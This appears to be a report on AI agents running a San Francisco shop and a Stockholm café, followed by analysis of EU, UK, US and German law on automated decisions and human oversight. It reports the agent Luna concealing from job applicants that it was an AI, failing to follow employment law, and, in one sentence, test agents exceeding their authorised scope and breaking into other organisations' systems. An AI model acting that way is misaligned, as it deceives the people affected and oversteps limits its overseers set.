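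Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

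People at Andon Labs kept some control over Luna's decisions. Moneywise reports that the company still approves significant purchases. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and shifts, mostly made without human input. It also mentions asking "the Board" about strategic uncertainties. Staff therefore monitored most decisions without approving them first (human-on-the-loop), but large purchases needed their approval (human-in-the-loop).

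People were also involved in Luna's first dismissal of an employee, which Andon Labs announced in August. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to The Next Web, all of Luna's important decisions up to then had followed a prompt from a person.

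After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German trade press. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed roughly the same amount for the AI model alone. Luna, the AI agent, was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs had also intervened several times because the agent did not reliably follow employment law.

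The third business is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona has run since 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Mona recruited staff, chose where to buy coffee beans, priced the menu, kept the accounts and applied for food permits, while human baristas made and served coffee. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

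The café was still not profitable in November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese news report. Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food because some pastries had gone to waste in the summer. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball. A barista said groups of customers walked out at lunchtime when they found nothing to eat. The report gives a different opening date from the earlier ones, so its other details may also be unreliable.

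None of these trials had a comparable shop with a human manager, so they are better evidence of the mistakes agents make than of whether people would have done better. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs says it never expected Luna to make a profit. The trials mostly tested day-to-day decisions, since people chose the cities and the premises. But Luna did decide what kind of shop to run, a strategic choice because the stock, prices and hiring follow from it. The poor sales may be due to that choice, the high prices or the location, and there is no way to tell which from a single shop.

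### What approval protects against

Some mistakes are too rare to appear in a trial but expensive enough to justify review. Suppose one in 10,000 decisions by the firm's warranty system leads to a $2 million loss, for example by telling a customer that a safe product is dangerous and forcing a recall. The expected loss is $200 per decision, far more than the $7.15 the reviewer saved above. But a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no such mistake, so the firm could conclude that it doesn't need a reviewer. The reviewer might also miss the mistake, since people are bad at spotting rare errors. A rule that sends every message about safety to a specialist would probably protect the firm better than a quick look at each claim.

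Firms also cannot write down everything they want. If the November report is right, Mona cut waste to almost nothing by giving up the lunch trade. A human manager might also pursue a target too narrowly, but one who saw customers leaving hungry would probably have ordered buns. Luna's instruction to make a profit didn't specify how it should treat staff either. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, approves of Luna's kindness to employees but points to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that, during tests, their agents had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

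In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet of the World Economic Forum argues that organisations have to give an agent the caution and unspoken limits that people bring to a job themselves. Duet blames Luna's and Mona's failures partly on vague goals and too little oversight, and proposes that organisations record what each agent may do, under what conditions and with whose oversight. They can then widen these permissions as the agent proves reliable. Such a record could have stopped Mona from overspending on tomatoes, but it would have been harder to specify in advance how much wasted food is worth accepting to keep customers.

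The people affected by a decision may also refuse to accept it from a machine, even if it is right. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include this risk in their formula for deciding which roles to automate. They score the loss of trust from automating a bank's branch advisers at about 0.90 out of 1, because customers expect to meet a person. They therefore recommend that AI assist while a person decides. The score is based on the researchers' assumptions about customers, not on customers' stated opinions. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, explaining that mentioning it in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Luna may have been wrong about that, but an employer who hides who is deciding cannot claim that staff have accepted the arrangement. Acceptance matters especially for dismissals, where some laws limit automated decisions.

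Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff, and Petersson publicly defended the dismissal as warranted. The Next Web expects liability to be harder to settle when no one is responsible for the agent. People can answer for decisions they didn't individually approve. The purchasing staff do this for the spare-parts system, which passes the test of meaningful human control, and they can explain the rules they wrote. But if an AI system closed a factory after weighing the evidence in its own way, the directors could accept the blame but might be unable to tell the 200 people who lost their jobs why.

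### Choosing which decisions to automate

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues turn several of these concerns into a procedure. Automating a role must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks: loss of tacit knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. The weighted average of the four scores must also be below 0.60. If a role passes each separate test but fails on the average, for example by scoring 0.65 on every risk, AI does the work and a person supervises. A role that fails on knowledge or resilience stays with a person.

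These tests take account of how hard automation would be to reverse and how much harm a mistake would do. The same two considerations apply to individual decisions. Frequency and speed of feedback also matter, because they determine whether a firm can learn how often the system is wrong.

| Criterion | Spare-parts order | Warranty claim | Closing the second factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Return the parts or use them later | Reopen the claim | Skilled staff leave and may not come back |
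| Stakes | Usually small | Usually small, occasionally large | $10 million and 200 jobs |
| Frequency | Many a day | 1,000 a month | Perhaps once in decades |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks | Weeks or months | Years, with no way to see the alternative |

The ordering system does well on all four criteria. Warranty claims do well enough that the firm can automate most of them if it sends the potentially expensive ones to a person. Closing the factory does badly on every criterion.

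Some strategic choices are easy to reverse at first, but they guide other choices, so they become harder to reverse as staff act on them. A firm that announces a move into premium products can easily change its mind a month later. After two years, it may have bought machinery, hired specialists and dropped its cheaper products, and it would have to undo all of that too.

A more general problem is that firms make few strategic decisions, so they have little evidence of how often an AI system's decisions would end in disaster. If a system made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the firm could be 95% confident that the true disaster rate was below about 0.3%. After ten strategic decisions without a disaster, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 26%. Even that estimate assumes that the firm would recognise a disaster within a reasonable time and that the supplier had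 not changed the model between decisions.

A firm has the least to gain from dropping human approval for strategic decisions because it makes so few of them. Reviewing 1,000 warranty claims a month at seven minutes each takes about 117 hours, whereas a board may make only two or three strategic choices a year. Even if the directors study each choice for several days, the value of their time is small compared with what the firm could lose from a wrong one.

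The same shortage of evidence makes it hard for a board to show that its review helps. Late-2025 models ranked Kickstarter projects better than experienced managers did, and directors who overrule a system that good may make its choices worse. But the firm can't tell whether its directors or its AI system is better at strategy, so combining the two is safer.

A firm can still give AI more freedom by breaking a strategic question into small tests. An agent with a fixed spending limit could offer the second factory's spare capacity to a few outside customers and report their responses a month later. Such a test is easy to abandon and produces evidence about the engineers' idea before the board has to decide what the factory is for.

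## What the law requires

European and British law restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. No comparable rule stops a firm from letting an AI system choose its products or markets. Under company law, directors are responsible for such choices and are expected to use their own judgement, but they are largely free to decide how they prepare for them.

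### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, EU or national law authorises it, or they explicitly consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

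Suppose the two-factory firm closes its second factory and can offer 50 of the 200 workers a job at the first. If software scores the workers and the firm automatically dismisses the 150 with the lowest scores, Article 22 applies. Article 22 almost certainly does not cover the decision to close the factory. That decision put all 200 jobs at risk, but it was based on costs and sales, not on an evaluation of any individual worker.

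A firm might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

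In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, the agency that produced it, would not have to explain it and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

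The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit scorer, the CJEU added that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and cannot use trade secrecy to refuse outright.

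The SCHUFA ruling comes close to the economists' distinction between formal and real authority. The banks had the right to decide, but the score usually determined the outcome. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), this was a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one consideration among several. Proof that the scores were accurate would probably not have helped SCHUFA, because the test is how much they influenced the outcome.

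The ruling is less directly relevant when one firm both produces the score and acts on it, because that firm has the information it needs to explain the result. The main question is then whether the manager who signs the dismissals contributes anything to the decision. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities rejected token involvement and asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

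### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make such decisions for most purposes if they tell the people affected and enable them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

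Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change in UK law as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". If a firm's human reviewer simply approves whatever the system decides, an EU firm needs an exception or has to stop, while a British firm usually needs only to add the safeguards. The British firm therefore has less reason to pretend that a person is deciding.

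In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, reviewers should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. They should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated.

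In one example from the ICO's draft, a factory worker's pay for each shift depends on an algorithm's predictions of his productivity. If nobody reviews the rate, the decision is solely automated. In another example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, but a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO treats the manager's review as meaningful human involvement.

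Designing the system does not count as involvement. Under the theory of meaningful human control, however, the purchasing staff can control spare-parts orders through rules they wrote earlier. But the ICO also says that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A rule that automatically cut the pay of anyone who arrived late three times might therefore fall outside the provisions, although it could hurt a worker as much as an elaborate prediction.

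Reviewing every decision can take a lot of time. If 600 people apply to the two-factory firm and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours. A recruiter who looks only at the 60 applicants the system ranks highest plays no part in the other 540 rejections. The firm could instead accept that those rejections are automated and offer a review to anyone who asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review after the decision "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement before the decision. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked, their 27 reviews would take four and a half hours. However, applicants who didn't suspect a mistake would probably not ask.

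Employers do not yet seem to meet these requirements fully. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that a wider range of safeguards will have to apply than its evidence suggests is in place.

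The guidance may also change. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO (2026), and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. On 13 November, the regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. They could exclude rubber-stamping or accept a fairly weak form of review.

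### Dismissal in California

California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 that will apply from January 2027 to businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as hiring and dismissal. These businesses must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A person's involvement counts only if they can interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and change the decision.

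In 2026, California also banned dismissal by AI alone, after its governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025. Such a ban might not affect the AI-run shop in San Francisco, because people there reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee. A court would have to examine how they reviewed it, since an employer could easily have someone sign every dismissal without considering it.

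### The AI Act and people who oversee systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out what oversight of "high-risk" systems should involve. In the workplace, these include systems intended for recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. A listed system may be exempt if it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision, but never if it profiles people. For example, software that sorts applications by date could be exempt, but not software that ranks the applicants.

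Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest duty, because people who know about the bias may still show it.

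Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These organisations must also monitor the systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If managers discourage staff from overriding the system, as some did at Polish job centres, the organisation would struggle to show that its overseers have real authority.

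These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk workplace systems on its list. Until then, European workers have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

Using an AI system to prepare the two-factory firm's options paper is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though the paper could lead to 200 dismissals. If a manager used the same system to choose which workers to dismiss, that use would be high-risk. The firm might also take on the developer's duties, because it would have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose that the supplier had not intended.

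The EU's Platform Work Directive should give stronger protection to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end their contract or account. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision and should receive a written reply within two weeks. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers normally need that national law to make a claim against a private company, so those in countries that missed the deadline may be unable to do so.

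The directive also forbids platforms to dismiss or punish overseers for doing their job, including overriding the system. This addresses a problem the EDPS describes, that people hesitate to overrule a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The AI Act requires authority and support for overseers but gives them no equivalent protection against dismissal, although an analyst in an ordinary firm may have the same fear as one at a delivery platform.

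### Can directors rely on an AI system?

Directors make strategic choices under more general rules. Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". Directors may take advice and delegate work if the company's constitution allows it. But in a 1999 case about the collapse of Barings Bank, the High Court held that directors must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise the work they delegate.

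Directors can therefore use an AI-drafted paper under section 173, but they cannot treat its recommendation as binding. A director who approves a paper in ten seconds without reading it may also breach the separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. When directors decide what would benefit the company, section 172 requires them to consider the likely long-term consequences of the decision and the interests of employees, among other things. If the paper looks only three years ahead and doesn't mention jobs, they should ask for more information.

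These duties are hard to enforce. Directors owe them to the company, so usually only the company, a liquidator, or shareholders acting on the company's behalf can bring a claim. The 200 workers cannot sue the directors under section 173 for failing to exercise independent judgment. Courts are also reluctant to question business decisions that directors made honestly and with reasonable care.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

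An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a legal person, so the wording suggests that directors could not claim this protection for relying on the system itself. An AI system also cannot be a director in Delaware, where every director must be a natural person. British law also allows only persons to be directors, so calling a product AI Board Member gives it no legal authority.

The protection can still cover AI output if a person presents it. If the finance director checks the options paper and submits it as her report, the board is relying on her. AI-written minutes may also count as company records. If the firm hires a consultancy that uses a language model, as Deloitte did in Australia, the directors could point to the consultancy's expertise. In each case, the law treats a person or a record as the source, although the AI system may have drawn the conclusions.

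The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that they could not rely on him because he knew too little about the terms. The court said that section 141(e) protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". By the same reasoning, a board would get little protection from relying on a finance director who could not explain the AI system's figures.

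### What German works councils can demand

German law gives employees more influence over AI than most employees have elsewhere, through works councils that they elect to represent them at their workplace. An employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss the effects on employees with it. If the council has to assess an AI system as part of its duties, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays.

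The council has a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which the employer needs its agreement to introduce. If they disagree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. German courts consider what the technology can do, whatever the employer intends. A drafting tool that records each planner's prompts could therefore require the council's agreement, even if the firm only wanted to produce board papers faster.

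In 2024, Hamburg's labour court reached a different result for ChatGPT and refused to stop its use. The employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, and the employer could not see what they did. So the council's power depends on whether a system can monitor staff, and has little to do with how much the system influences the firm's strategy.

Closing a factory gives the works council other rights. In a company with more than 20 eligible employees, the employer must inform the council and negotiate with it over whether, when and how to close the factory. The council cannot veto the closure, but it can usually insist on a social plan, which compensates or otherwise helps the people affected, and the conciliation committee can impose one. The employer must also give the council a chance to comment before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

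These rights could reveal facts that the AI system omitted. A council might tell the board that the best machinists would retire rather than move, or present the engineers' idea of making parts for other manufacturers. The council would be more likely to change the decision if it learned of the options paper while the firm was still drafting it. The employer should consult before settling its plans, but there may be little room for other options once the directors have spent months comparing closure with conversion.

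### Which steps the law reaches

The table follows the two-factory decision through its six steps. It combines British and EU rules with German rules on works councils, so no firm would face all of them at one site.

| Step | What the law reaches | What it mostly leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Works councils' right to hear about AI plans | Which questions the board discusses |
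| Gathering information | Use of data about identifiable staff | Which costs and forecasts the system selects |
| Drafting options | Systems that evaluate staff, under the AI Act from December 2027 | The problem, the options and the time horizon |
| Approving | Directors' duties of judgement and care | How directors test the paper |
| Recording | The duty to keep minutes | Whether AI drafts them |
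| Carrying out | Consultation, selection for dismissal and Article 22 | The commercial reasons for the closure |

Most of the detailed protection applies at the last step, when workers face dismissal. In the UK, an employer that proposes 100 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must start consultation at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. The consultation must cover ways of avoiding dismissals. A worker can also challenge the way the firm selected her for redundancy. But she has no right to know that the AI system compared the options over three years instead of five, even if that is why the board chose closure.

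The reasoning in the SCHUFA case would fit the options paper well, because if boards almost always followed such papers, the paper could be called the decision. But the CJEU was interpreting a law that protects people from automated evaluation of their personal data, and a paper about factory costs contains little or no such data. Extending the reasoning to strategy would require new legislation that defined which choices were strategic and who could complain.

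There are reasons not to regulate strategy in the same way as decisions about individuals. A rejected loan applicant usually has no part in choosing the lender's software, while shareholders can replace directors who rely on a bad system. Courts are also poorly placed to decide whether a firm should enter a new market. The first argument is weaker for employees, who are also harmed by a bad strategy but usually cannot dismiss the board.

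### Do oversight rules give false comfort?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and often fail to improve the result. The policies may do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial system. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

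The EDPS gives examples that fit this criticism, though it offers no legal interpretation. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

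Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. A firm could gather similar evidence for warranty claims by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch before it relies on them. It makes too few strategic decisions to test oversight of those in the same way.

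Newer oversight rules go beyond a human signature. The ICO's draft covers timing and understanding, Article 26 covers training and authority, and the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from retaliation. These improve on a rule that only puts a person in the process, but they are not evidence that a trained person with enough authority can find one serious error in 200 otherwise sound documents.

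A different reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A worker facing dismissal may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can understand her and will answer for the decision. She may also provide facts the system never had, such as that she was late because she was taking her child to hospital. Staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline could correct the tool because they had information of their own, and an appeal gives a reviewer the same advantage. The right to contest a decision is therefore easier to defend against Green's criticism than a duty to approve every recommendation beforehand, although it helps only people who know about the decision and can challenge it.

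Green's alternative has a similar weakness, since people would also have to judge the agency's evidence and could approve it without reading it carefully. But they would review a system once, with time to call in experts, while an overseer may face hundreds of cases a week. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, a firm should presume that the system is deciding by itself and build its safeguards accordingly. A firm can take this precaution without waiting for new legislation.
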